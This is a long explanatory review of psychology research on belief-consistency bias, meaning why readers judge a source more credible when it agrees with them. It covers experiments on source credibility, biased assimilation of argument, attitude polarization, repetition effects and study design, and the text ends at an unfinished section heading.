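# Belief-consistency bias: why people find a source more credible when they agree with it

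## Source credibility, prior belief and how the effect is measured

People tend to find a source more credible when it tells them what they already believe. Researchers have collected data on this since at least 1951, first with newspaper and magazine articles and more recently with social media posts and AI output. The tendency matters because most of what people know about medicine, economics or distant events comes from others, and readers who trust only sources they agree with have few ways to discover their mistakes.

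Suppose Ruth and Daniel read the same newspaper column, which argues that rent control reduces the supply of housing. Ruth has thought so for years. Daniel supports rent control and thinks the claim is false. Ruth thinks the columnist knows the subject and gives a fair account of it, while Daniel thinks the columnist picked the studies that suit landlords. Neither had heard of the columnist before, so the difference must come from the views they already held.

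The belief-consistency effect is that difference measured across many readers, which is the gap in rated credibility between those who already agreed with a message and those who did not. A reader's prior belief is what they thought about the claim before reading, so the column is a belief-consistent message for Ruth and a belief-inconsistent one for Daniel. Only the part of the gap that exceeds what the evidence warrants is a bias. If Ruth has good grounds for her view, a columnist who arrives at the same view has given her some evidence of competence, and Bayesian models of reliability can be used to work out how much.

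### What readers judge when they judge a source

Source credibility is how expert, trustworthy and unbiased a reader thinks the author is. According to *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (2015), Aristotle thought a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will. In the 1950s, a group of psychologists at Yale reduced this list to expertise and trustworthiness. Later scales restored good will, and some added composure or attractiveness.

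Expertise is the ability to know the truth about a topic. In the older view, trustworthiness covers everything to do with motive. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* (2004) gives a typical definition, in which the reader judges whether the communicator wants to tell the truth or to bias the information for selfish ends, such as commercial gain. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, set out to separate dishonesty from bias, which this definition combines. An untrustworthy source may deceive on purpose, while a biased source has a skewed view of the available information and may report it sincerely. A mother who says that her son is the best violinist in the orchestra is not lying, and she may know a good deal about violins, but people would not trust her to judge the auditions impartially.

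The separation matters here because Daniel can accept that the columnist is sincere and still rate the column lower for its slant. A questionnaire that covers only honesty and expertise would miss his objection. Such questionnaires can still be expected because the two-part definition is still in use. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) defines source credibility as trustworthiness and expertise.

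Message credibility, unlike source credibility, is how accurate, authentic and believable a reader finds the text itself. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) varied the source of short factual statements, but they measured message credibility by asking participants to rate each statement from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The terms used in a study do not always make clear which kind of credibility was measured. In *Misinformation mayhem* (2025), a study of TikTok content about ADHD, participants rated the content for "expertise" and "trustworthiness", and those who saw misinformation rated it higher for expertise than other participants rated accurate material. These ratings were of the content, so they do not clearly show what participants thought of the people who made it.

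Attitude change, meaning whether the reader's own opinion moves, is another separate outcome. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, invented a news outlet named "24hr Nation". They told some American respondents that it had won a prize for independent journalism and met every standard of a media watchdog, and told others that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award" and severely violated those standards. The bad reports cut trust in the outlet by 0.548 points on a five-point scale, compared with respondents who heard nothing about its quality. The outlet's reputation had much less effect on opinions. It made no detectable difference to how far respondents accepted the outlet's article on subsidies for short-time work, and on gun control and tariffs a good reputation helped mainly the articles that argued the Republican side. So Daniel could come to think better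 of the columnist without changing his opinion on rent control, and a study that measured only that opinion would miss the change.

### Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning

Researchers often use two broader terms, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, as if they were interchangeable. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In a much-cited review, *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) also includes partiality toward an expectation or a working hypothesis. Motivated reasoning is reasoning guided by the wish to reach a particular conclusion.

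Motivated reasoning is one possible cause of confirmation bias. The behavioural economics entry *Confirmation bias* mentions others, including anchoring and primacy effects, in which people rely too heavily on whatever they met first. A doctor who settles on influenza in the first minute may interpret every later symptom as influenza, despite having no stake in the answer. People can also want their beliefs to be false. A patient who believes that a lump is probably cancer, but badly wants it not to be, will seize on evidence *against* the belief if that wish guides their reasoning.

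In politics, the effects of belief and desire are hard to separate, because people usually want their political beliefs to be true. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, point out that much of the research that refers to motivated processing never measured discomfort, which would be the strongest evidence for it. When people rate evidence for their own side as better than comparable evidence for the other side, psychologists call this biased assimilation, but the term doesn't identify the cause. Daniel might have rated the columnist low because he wanted his belief to be true, because he anchored on it, or because he made a sensible inference from it.

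### The better-known effect runs the other way

Most research on source credibility studies how the source affects the reader's beliefs. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on current issues, each with a source named at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, and others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

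Across the four topics, the net share of cases in which students moved toward the article's position was 23.0% for credible sources and 6.6% for discredited ones. The students learned the facts equally well from both. Four weeks later the difference in opinion had nearly disappeared, because agreement with the credible sources had fallen and agreement with the discredited ones had risen.

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, pooled 53 data sets with 4,502 participants. They express the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average opinions in standard deviations. Readers of a credible source ended up 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations closer to the message than readers of a non-credible one, depending on the statistical model. About two weeks later, the difference was 0.21 or 0.23. The effect was largest, at 0.75, among readers who had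 neither a prior attitude nor much knowledge of the subject, compared with 0.24 among those who had both a prior attitude and a lot of knowledge.

Kumkale and colleagues included only experiments whose participants saw the "credible" source as more credible. Their figures therefore measure how credibility affects readers once they see a source as credible, while the belief-consistency effect concerns how they come to see it that way. One concern is that the two effects could form a loop, in which people trust sources that agree with them and then adopt new opinions from those sources.

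### How a study measures the gap

Researchers ask for people's opinions before the reading, because an opinion collected afterward may already have moved toward an author the reader liked. In that case the source would have influenced the belief, rather than the belief influencing how the source was judged. Hovland and Weiss asked five days before the reading, in what looked like a general survey by a "National Opinion Survey Council", and then had the senior experimenter appear as a guest lecturer so that students would not connect the two. Amaddio and colleagues mixed their questions about gun control with questions about other topics. Later they gave all participants the same false claim about guns and crime in Kentucky and the same correction from an automated fact-checker, and had them rate the fact-checker for bias and reliability.

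The simplest design gives everyone the same text, but it compares two kinds of people, who may differ in more than whether they agree with the text. Supporters of rent control, for example, may be harsher critics of newspaper columns in general. Researchers can address this by using a pair of texts that are as alike as possible in facts and style but reach opposite conclusions. Hovland and Weiss wrote such pairs, with an equal number of facts in each version but a different emphasis and conclusion.

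A little algebra shows why this helps. Suppose that a reader's rating of an author is the sum of a constant, a term *g* for how generous the reader's side is, a term *q* for how good the text is, and a bonus *m* if the text agrees with the reader. Subtract the ratings of disagreeing readers from those of agreeing readers, separately for each text:

- on the text in favour, the gap is *m* + *g*(supporters) − *g*(opponents);
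- on the text against, the gap is *m* + *g*(opponents) − *g*(supporters).

Both groups read the same text, so the quality term drops out of each line. Averaging the two lines cancels the generosity terms and leaves *m*, the belief-consistency effect. With a single text, one cannot separate *m* from the difference in generosity. Even the mirrored design measures only the effect, not the bias, because experimenters cannot assign prior beliefs at random and some readers have good reasons for theirs.

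### Interactions and crossed designs

An author label is a statement, true or false, of who or what wrote the accompanying text. It is harder to determine whether a label weakens the belief-consistency effect than whether it changes ratings. The following average ratings of an author, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented and assume equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing readers.

| | Agreeing readers | Disagreeing readers | Average | Gap |
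|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Label A | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Label B | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.4 |

Label A lowers the author's rating by 0.6 points among all readers, so the gap doesn't change. Label B lowers the rating by 0.7 points among those who agree and raises it by 0.5 among those who disagree, which removes three quarters of the gap. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Its size here is the gap with the label minus the gap without it, which is zero for label A and −1.2 for label B.

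A researcher who varied only the label and looked only at the averages would get this backwards and conclude that label A matters and label B does almost nothing. A researcher who put label B on every text and varied only the agreement would find a gap of 0.4 but couldn't know that it had ever been larger. To fill in all four cells, a study needs a crossed design, which varies both the label and whether the message agrees with the reader.

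Experiments have found both interacting and additive effects. *The Dr. House Effect* (2026), which examined whether rude experts persuade better, found an interaction between expertise and politeness. Readers rated polite non-experts as less biased than impolite ones (2.08 against 3.55), but politeness made no detectable difference to the perceived bias of experts. Nadarevic and colleagues found no interaction between source credibility and repetition. A credible source and previous exposure to a statement each raised its perceived truth, and the two effects added up.

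Hovland and Weiss's 1951 study had a crossed design, since each article came with a trusted or a distrusted name and some students already agreed with it. They asked the students whether the author had been fair or had written a one-sided report. Under a credible name, 78.3% of the students who already agreed called the author fair, against 57.9% of the rest, a gap of about 20 points. Under a name of low credibility, the figures were 60.5% and 51.9%, a gap of about 9. The gap was wider under the credible name, but Hovland and Weiss did not test this interaction, and they counted students with no opinion among those who disagreed. With between 43 and 79 ratings in each cell, the 12-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of roughly 12 points, so it could easily be chance.

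In a crossed experiment with readers spread evenly over four cells, the difference between the two belief-consistency gaps has twice the standard error of the average gap. Detecting that a label halves the belief-consistency effect would take about nine times as many readers as detecting the average effect. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess planned for 2,500 participants, which they calculated was enough to find small main effects, but they acknowledged that they might have lacked the power to detect an interaction between their outlet's reputation and its persuasiveness. A crossed experiment with a few hundred readers that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that the label doesn't change the gap.

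## How prior belief changes the judgment of an argument

Daniel reads an argument that rent control reduces the supply of housing and notices that it conflicts with what he thinks. He spends a little time trying to remember evidence against it, perhaps a city where rents stayed low and builders kept building, so he has two or three objections in mind when he judges the argument. Ruth reads the same argument, notices no conflict and moves on. She has no objections in mind, so it seems strong to her.

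Edwards and Smith (1996) proposed roughly this model in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*. Reading an argument automatically brings to mind what the reader already believes about the subject. If the two conflict, the reader deliberately searches memory for material against the argument's premise or conclusion. The results of that search go into the final judgment, along with other considerations that may be fair. Daniel's objections may all be good, but the bias is that Ruth could have found the same objections and didn't look for them.

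If the model is right, people should rate arguments that contradict their beliefs as weaker, take longer to read them and come up with more objections to them. Researchers have been testing the prediction about ratings the longest.

### Two studies of the death penalty

Most later work starts from an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They argued that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018; in print 2020), Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with almost the same materials. Their online appendix gives the 1979 results alongside their own.

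Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views on capital punishment, half supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two fictitious studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding, so the comparison of neighbouring states supported deterrence for some students and counted against it for others.

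For each study, the students first saw a card with only the result and said how far it had changed their views. They then read how the researchers had done the study, what critics said and how the researchers replied. In one of the reports, as Guess and Coppock adapted it, the state with the death penalty had more murders in eight of ten pairs of states. Critics objected that a different ten pairs might have shown the opposite, and the researchers replied with a second set, in which seven of ten pairs showed the same result. After reading these materials, the students rated each study on scales from −8 to 8.

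The table shows each side's ratings of how well the studies were conducted, both in 1979 and in the replication. Guess and Coppock ran the replication online in 2014 with 50 supporters and 68 opponents. The gap is the agreeing side's average rating minus the disagreeing side's.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 3.6 |
| 1979, study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
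| 2014, study finding deterrence | 4.0 | −0.6 | 4.6 |
| 2014, study finding no deterrence | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Averaging the two gaps cancels out any tendency of one group to rate all studies higher. The belief-consistency effect is then about 2.5 points in 1979 and 3.0 points in 2014, or 2.7 and 3.2 for ratings of how convincing the studies were. Supporters of the death penalty did give higher ratings overall, by more than a point in both years. As a result, the 1979 effect would have come out at 3.6 points if the experiment had used only the study finding deterrence, and at 1.3 if it had used only the other study.

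Both groups harshly rated the study they disagreed with, which fits the original explanation's claim that people are critical of evidence against their view. The ratings fit less well with its other claim, that people take agreeable evidence at face value, because the opponents in 1979 gave even the study on their own side a slightly negative rating for quality.

### Whether mixed evidence drives people apart

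Lord and colleagues also claimed that mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart, which psychologists call attitude polarization. This would make sense if each side counted only the study it liked, because each would then see the same pair of studies as support for its own view. By the end of the 1979 experiment, supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 1.5 points toward it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points away from it. In the 2014 replication, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

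These figures are people's own estimates of how much they had changed, and a supporter asked this may simply restate which side they are on. A safer method is to ask the same opinion question before and after the reading and compare the answers. According to Guess and Coppock's appendix, no replication that did this had found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find polarization, but in the changes that people reported, across four studies in which people's ratings of essays depended substantially on their views. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. They distinguished it from cases in which someone who starts out neutral forms a moderate opinion.

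The 1979 students' reports also changed partway through the experiment. After seeing only the card with the result, both groups said they had moved towards the evidence. Supporters reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty after reading that it doesn't deter murder, and opponents reported moving 0.4 points in its favour after reading that it does. After reading the methods and criticisms, supporters said the same unwelcome study had left them 0.7 points *more* in favour, and opponents said theirs had left them 0.9 points more against. This fits the idea that people need objections before they can resist a result, although here the experimenters supplied the objections instead of leaving the students to find their own.

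A bigger problem is that the 1979 experiment had no control group. All the students read one study on each side, so it's impossible to know what they would have said after reading something else. Guess and Coppock dealt with this by randomly assigning people to different amounts of evidence. In their capital punishment experiment, 686 people (the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*) read two reports, each of which found that the death penalty reduces crime, that it increases crime, or that there is no clear pattern. They estimate that people who read two reports in favour of deterrence ended up about one point more convinced of it, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two reports against it. This was true of both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty itself moved in the same direction in both groups, but by less, 0.7 points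 among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

They ran two more experiments on other issues. One surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control in June 2016, beginning about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando. Evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by seven or eight percentage points among people who had favoured them, though a broader measure of their policy views barely changed. In the other, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who saw two videos against raising it preferred a wage about $1.70 lower than supporters who saw one video on each side. Among opponents, two videos in favour raised the preferred wage by about 60 cents, though that estimate is less certain.

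Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant at the 5% level. The one exception was tiny and could easily have been due to chance. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that, because these estimates are averages, they cannot rule out that a minority moved the other way. They also point out that people may react differently in a heated argument than to a dry report on a screen, and that outside an experiment many people would avoid the report.

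The 1979 claim about ratings held up in later research, but the claim about polarization did not, at least as a description of what usually happens. These results are consistent because people can learn from evidence they rate poorly. Suppose Daniel puts the probability that rent control reduces supply at 10% before reading the column and 13% afterward, while Ruth goes from 90% to 92%. He may still call the column bad and she may still call it good, but both have moved toward the columnist's view, and the gap between them has narrowed from 80 points to 79.

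### The search for objections

Edwards and Smith tried to observe the extra scrutiny that Lord and colleagues had inferred from ratings. They asked 54 University of Michigan students, whose opinions had been surveyed four to six weeks earlier, to rate 14 short arguments, two on each of seven issues. On the death penalty, the argument for abolition was that courts might sentence innocent people to death, and the argument against it was that someone who has been executed will never commit another crime. Edwards and Smith told the students to judge only how well each conclusion followed from the reason given, and to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion.

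On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated the arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as the ones they agreed with. The average argument took about 12 seconds to read. Students took longer to read the ones they disagreed with on all seven issues, and the difference was statistically significant on the same five. The two exceptions were death sentences for murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Students said they knew least about these two issues, and both were among the three they felt least strongly about, so they may have been less able and less inclined to argue back.

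For a second experiment, Edwards and Smith recruited 85 Brown University students who knew roughly the same amount about the death penalty, and gave them the argument about innocent people. Students who disagreed with its conclusion listed an average of 5.21 thoughts about it, compared with 3.45 for students who agreed. Those who felt most strongly gave the lowest ratings to an argument that contradicted their beliefs and listed the most objections to it, but they also tended to repeat themselves. In the first experiment, one student who objected to a ban on adoption by gay couples wrote that these couples can provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then, as a separate point, that they can provide as much monitoring and financial support.

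People listed more thoughts about an argument when they disagreed with it than when they agreed. This helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that supporters of the death penalty have more arguments for it in memory and opponents have more against it, so everyone recalls mostly their own side's material without searching any harder. If that were the explanation, people should have listed about as many thoughts whether they agreed or not.

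Both the listed thoughts and the reading times leave some room for doubt. The students listed their thoughts after giving their ratings, so some of the objections may be justifications for ratings they had already given. The reading times don't have this problem, because the computer recorded them before the students gave any rating, but people may also read their own side's arguments faster because they have seen them before. Edwards and Smith did not measure how familiar the arguments were. They argued that familiarity alone wouldn't explain why the students who took longer also tended to list more thoughts.

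Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that one-line arguments were too mild to provoke much reaction, so they took theirs from the publications of political groups, including the National Rifle Association and the Brady Anti-Handgun Coalition. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. Each student rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. Taber and Lodge told the students to set their feelings aside and warned that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

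This didn't remove the effect. The balance of ratings differed between the students most opposed to a policy and those most in favour of it by an estimated 33 to 47% of the length of the scale, depending on the issue and the experiment. Among the third of students who scored highest on a test of political knowledge, the difference was 48 to 67%. Among the third who scored lowest, only one of the four estimates was distinguishable from zero. Knowing more doesn't necessarily make people fairer, because it also gives them more grounds for objecting to an argument.

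The reading times followed the same pattern. On average, students took only a second or two longer to read arguments they disagreed with, a difference of borderline significance. For the most knowledgeable students and those with the strongest attitudes, the increase was 25 to 50%. Students who knew little and had weak attitudes took longer to read the arguments they agreed with. In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts. They made more comments on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, and nearly all of those comments were hostile. In some comments, students said only that they disliked the argument or its conclusion, so not every low rating came from a search for objections.

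Taber and Lodge did find polarization in some groups, and they measured attitudes before and after the task instead of relying on people's own estimates. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, attitudes were on average 27% more extreme afterward. This is harder to dismiss than the 1979 result, but the experiment again had no control group, so students may have hardened their views just from spending an hour thinking about politics and answering the same questions repeatedly. Guess and Coppock looked separately at Democrats, Republicans and people with extreme attitudes, and found no reliable sign that any of these groups moved away from the evidence. They did not measure political knowledge, however, so well-informed people may still polarize when most others don't.

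In another part of the same experiments, students chose eight of 16 arguments to read on a computer, seeing only which group had made each argument before they opened it. Knowledgeable students chose groups on their own side 70 to 75% of the time, despite instructions to be even-handed. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

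### When quality is held fixed

People can reasonably disagree about how strong an argument for gun control is, which makes it hard to say that any particular rating is wrong. In deductive logic this difficulty disappears, because a conclusion either follows from its premises or it doesn't. Consider this syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

- All dogs are mammals.
- Some mammals live in people's homes.
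- Therefore, some dogs live in people's homes.

All three statements are true, and many people would accept the argument, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises would still be true if all the mammals in people's homes were cats. Replacing "live in people's homes" with "can fly" makes the mistake obvious. Some mammals, such as bats, can fly, but it doesn't follow that some dogs can. The argument has the same form and its premises are still true, so the only important change is that the conclusion is now unbelievable.

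According to Edwards and Smith's summary of the research, people are more likely to accept an invalid conclusion by mistake when it agrees with what they already believe. Psychologists call this belief bias. Edwards and Smith doubted that it has the same cause as the effect in their own experiments. Most theories at the time attributed belief bias to a shortcut that people use when a logical problem is too hard for them, but the arguments in these experiments had a single premise and were easy to follow. If Edwards and Smith were right, people may judge an argument by its conclusion even when they can follow the reasoning.

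Researchers can also change a study's results while keeping its quality fixed. In *Publication Prejudices*, Michael Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described identical experimental procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical perspective, and they agreed poorly with one another. Because reviewers are scientists with their own theories, they can bring the same biases to peer review, which Taber and Lodge mention as one of the safeguards that keep scientists' biases from doing too much damage. Being harder on a surprising result may not always be irrational, though, since a surprising result can itself be a sign that something went wrong.

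### Easy texts and unwelcome claims

Most readers of science can't check the methods, so they may judge a claim by whether they can understand the text. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, tested how this combines with prior belief. The participants were 43 students at German universities who all strongly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two attributed climate change to human activity (methane emissions or the clearing of woodland) and two to natural causes (changes in solar activity or in the earth's orbit). In each pair, one text was full of technical terms and abbreviations and the other used everyday words. The main claim was always in plain language so that students could tell whether they agreed with it.

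Plain wording helped only the texts that students already agreed with. On a seven-point scale, agreement with a belief-consistent claim was 5.63 after an easy text and 4.79 after a difficult one. For belief-inconsistent claims it was 3.16 and 2.95, a difference that could easily be chance. The pattern was clearer when Scharrer and colleagues asked how credible the author was. Credibility ratings for belief-consistent texts were 5.40 if the text was easy and 3.95 if it was difficult, compared with 3.26 and 3.02 for belief-inconsistent texts. Belief consistency therefore raised credibility by about 2.1 points for easy texts and 0.9 for difficult ones.

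These gaps can't be attributed to belief alone. The sample included no sceptics, whose ratings could have offset differences between the texts. The texts that blamed natural causes also contradict the scientific consensus, so their authors may partly deserve the low ratings. The effect of the wording is easier to interpret because the easy and difficult versions made the same claims.

The students also don't seem to have been very confident in rejecting the texts they disagreed with. They rated their ability to judge the claim from what they already knew at an average of 4.04 after belief-consistent texts and 3.20 after belief-inconsistent ones. They were least inclined to consult an expert after an easy text that they agreed with. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that reading something that contradicts their beliefs reminds people how little they know. If so, Daniel might doubt his own ability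 to judge the column as well as look for objections to it, whereas Ruth gets no such reminder and may trust a simple column too readily.

Scharrer and colleagues asked one question about the author's credibility. The other experiments asked people to judge only studies, arguments or manuscripts, and people can have a low opinion of an argument without having a low opinion of the person who made it. Daniel may think the column is weak because the columnist knows little about housing, because the columnist slants the evidence, or because a capable and honest writer got this one wrong. He could rate the argument equally low in all three cases, but he would have a reason to distrust the columnist's next column only in the first two.

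## How agreement changes the judgment of a source

Daniel thinks the claim is false, but to distrust the next column, he also has to infer that the writer is ignorant or slanted. Ruth thinks the claim is true, so she can infer that the columnist knows something about housing. The simplest way to study this kind of inference is to show people a claim without the author's name and ask them to guess where it came from.

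### Guessing the source from the claim

In one experiment from *Evolving Informational Credentials* (Fragale and Heath, 2004), described by Nieman Lab (2020), people saw statements either two or five times. One statement was that the wax in Cup-o-Noodles cups gives rats cancer. Fragale and Heath then told the participants that some statements came from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, and others from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and asked them to work out which came from which. The more often people had seen a statement, the more likely they were to assign it to *Consumer Reports*.

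Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, which psychologists call the truth effect. In the usual demonstration, people see a series of statements and later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025). Researchers have found the effect with advertising, rumours, health claims and political opinions. It is useful here because experimenters can make some claims more believable than others by choosing which ones a person sees most often.

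People who had seen the claim about the wax five times had no better evidence for it than people who had seen it twice, so they had no good reason to credit it to a better magazine. They seem to have reasoned, sensibly, that if *Consumer Reports* is right more often than the *National Enquirer*, a true statement is more likely to have come from *Consumer Reports*. The mistake came earlier, when repetition made the statement seem true. This may matter most when people have forgotten where they read something. Ruth has believed for years that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and she may now assume she learned it from an economist when she heard it from her landlord.

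These participants were matching statements to two publications whose reputations they already knew, which they could do without thinking any better of *Consumer Reports*. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach, 2025) tested whether repetition also improves people's opinion of a source. In the first experiment, 90 people saw 40 statements, each from a different person, and half of the statements were repeats. They rated the repeated statements as truer and the people who made them as more credible.

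In a second experiment, with 65 people, participants also found new statements more credible when they came from someone whose earlier statement had been a repeat. The third experiment, with 180 people, left out the initial truth ratings, and the effect did not appear. This would make sense if people have to decide that a statement is true before they give its source any credit. However, the effect did appear in the fourth and largest experiment, with 435 people, whatever task they did while they saw the sources and statements together. People therefore probably don't need to judge the statement deliberately. They may still be inferring that someone who says true things is reliable, or the ease of reading a familiar statement may make the person who made it seem more credible.

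Either process could produce a belief-consistency effect without any wish to be right, because people have usually heard their own side's claims more often. The politically knowledgeable students in Taber and Lodge's experiments mostly chose to read arguments from their own side. A columnist who repeats one of those arguments may seem more credible to them just because it is familiar. This is only a possible explanation, because repeating a statement in an experiment influences people much less than holding an opinion for years.

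### Expected and unexpected claims

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested two Bayesian models of reliability in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, measuring more directly how a claim affects people's judgment of its source. They asked people to rate a source, gave them one claim from it, and then had them rate the source again.

In one scenario, some participants read that a man named Michael was a clinical nurse specialist, and others read that he was a drug addict. They rated his reliability from 0 to 10, without being given a definition of "reliable". Then they imagined Michael telling them about one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and rated his reliability again. In the expected version he recommended lots to drink, and in the unexpected version he recommended valium.

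Collins and colleagues ran this experiment twice. The first time, 131 people, recruited mostly through mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, each read six scenarios. The second time, 79 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each read five. The table shows the average change in rated reliability and the range that, according to their analysis, has a 95% probability of containing the true change.

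| | After an expected claim | After an unexpected claim |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +0.45 (0.18 to 0.74) | −1.12 (−1.43 to −0.80) |
| Second experiment | +0.51 (0.20 to 0.83) | −0.20 (−0.64 to 0.22) |

A single ordinary remark raised a source's reliability by about half a point in both experiments. An odd remark lowered it by more than a point in the first experiment. The second experiment was inconclusive about odd remarks, because its range includes both no change and a fall of more than half a point.

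The unexpected claims may not have seemed very odd to the Mechanical Turk group. Collins and colleagues had asked other participants, recruited in the same two ways, to rate how convincing the claims were before any source was named. On a scale from 0 to 10, the unexpected claims averaged 2.96 among those recruited like the first group and 4.31, close to the midpoint, among those recruited on Mechanical Turk. If the Mechanical Turk group also found the claims only slightly implausible, they had little reason to think less of whoever made them.

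These averages combine sources that seemed reliable at the start with sources that didn't, so they don't show whether a good reputation protects a source. Wertgen and Richter (2020) varied both the plausibility of the message and the expertise of the source. *Whom to trust?* (Krogulska, Izdebska and colleagues, 2023) reports that they found plausibility affected the source's credibility whether or not the source was described as an expert. Knowing that someone is an expert apparently doesn't stop people from judging them by what they say.

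### Whether the judgment carries over

Asking people to rate Michael twice, with one claim in between, encourages them to change their answer, so Collins and colleagues removed all questions about reliability from their third experiment. The 416 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, read that they had heard Michael, a nurse, recommend either fluids or valium to someone, and that he later told them a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. Fluentem doesn't exist, so participants had no opinion of it. They rated only how convincing this second claim was, from 0 to 10. A third group read the second claim without the first.

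People were less convinced about Fluentem, as we would expect if Michael's claim about valium had lowered their opinion of him. The second claim scored 0.64 points higher after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one, with a range of 0.24 to 1.05. The second claim was usually on a related subject rather than the same one. For example, a sports reporter made a prediction about a horse race and then one about a yacht race.

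It's unclear whether people mainly trust a source more after it says something they expect or less after it says something they don't. Compared with people who read only the second claim, those who first read an unexpected claim were 0.56 points less convinced, while those who first read an expected claim were only 0.09 points more convinced. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from distrust after an unexpected claim, but Collins and colleagues considered both comparisons inconclusive. The pattern was also different in the second experiment, where the rise after an expected claim was clear but the fall after an unexpected one was not.

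The third experiment is consistent with the worry that credibility and belief could reinforce each other. Collins and colleagues also tested the effect of the source by itself. In two experiments, with 99 and 79 people, participants rated a claim, learned who had made it and rated it again. Reliable sources raised belief in the claim by 1.84 and 2.23 points. Unreliable sources lowered it by 0.72 and 1.73 points, so people treated a claim from an unreliable source as evidence that the claim was false.

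This could make disagreement worse. If Daniel decides from one column that the columnist is a mouthpiece for landlords, the next column may make him more confident that the opposite of what it says is true. Collins and colleagues point out that this can start without people catching a source in an error. Their participants found the claims surprising but didn't know they were wrong. People meet many more surprising claims than claims they can prove false, so they have many more occasions to downgrade a source.

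When people have more to keep track of, their judgment of a source doesn't always affect how often they copy its answers. Krogulska and colleagues had 72 students answer 48 easy trivia questions while seeing the answers of two supposed earlier participants. One was right 83% of the time and the other 50%, no better than guessing. The students then answered 288 difficult questions with the same two sources to help them. Afterward, more students named the better source as the better one than named the other, but they hadn't copied its answers more often than the other's.

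In two further experiments, students studied the correct answers to the difficult questions before the test. They relied more on the better source if the test came immediately, but not if it came a day later. Apparently, people can tell which source is usually right and still not rely on it more, at least when they must compare the source with facts they only half remember. Readers of a newspaper columnist are often in this position. One strange claim from a nurse is much easier to remember than a long record of right and wrong claims.

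### Expectation without opinion

Collins and colleagues varied whether a claim was expected, not whether it agreed with an opinion people cared about. Hardly anyone has strong feelings about the treatment of coughs. The results therefore show that people judge a source by its claims even when they have no strong opinion to defend, but not how much more they do so when they have one.

Their comparison also differs from the belief-consistency effect because the two groups read different messages, one of which gave better advice. A nurse who recommends valium for a cough is less reliable than one who recommends fluids, so a lower rating may be completely fair. On rent control, Ruth and Daniel each think the other is giving bad advice, as the first nurse did.

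An experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) comes closer to testing the effect of agreement itself. According to Krogulska and colleagues, people made judgments about what they saw and received advice from several sources. They relied more on the sources that generally agreed with their own first answers. The subject was still one that nobody feels strongly about, so people can prefer sources that agree with them even when no cause or political party is involved.

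### Who counts as an expert

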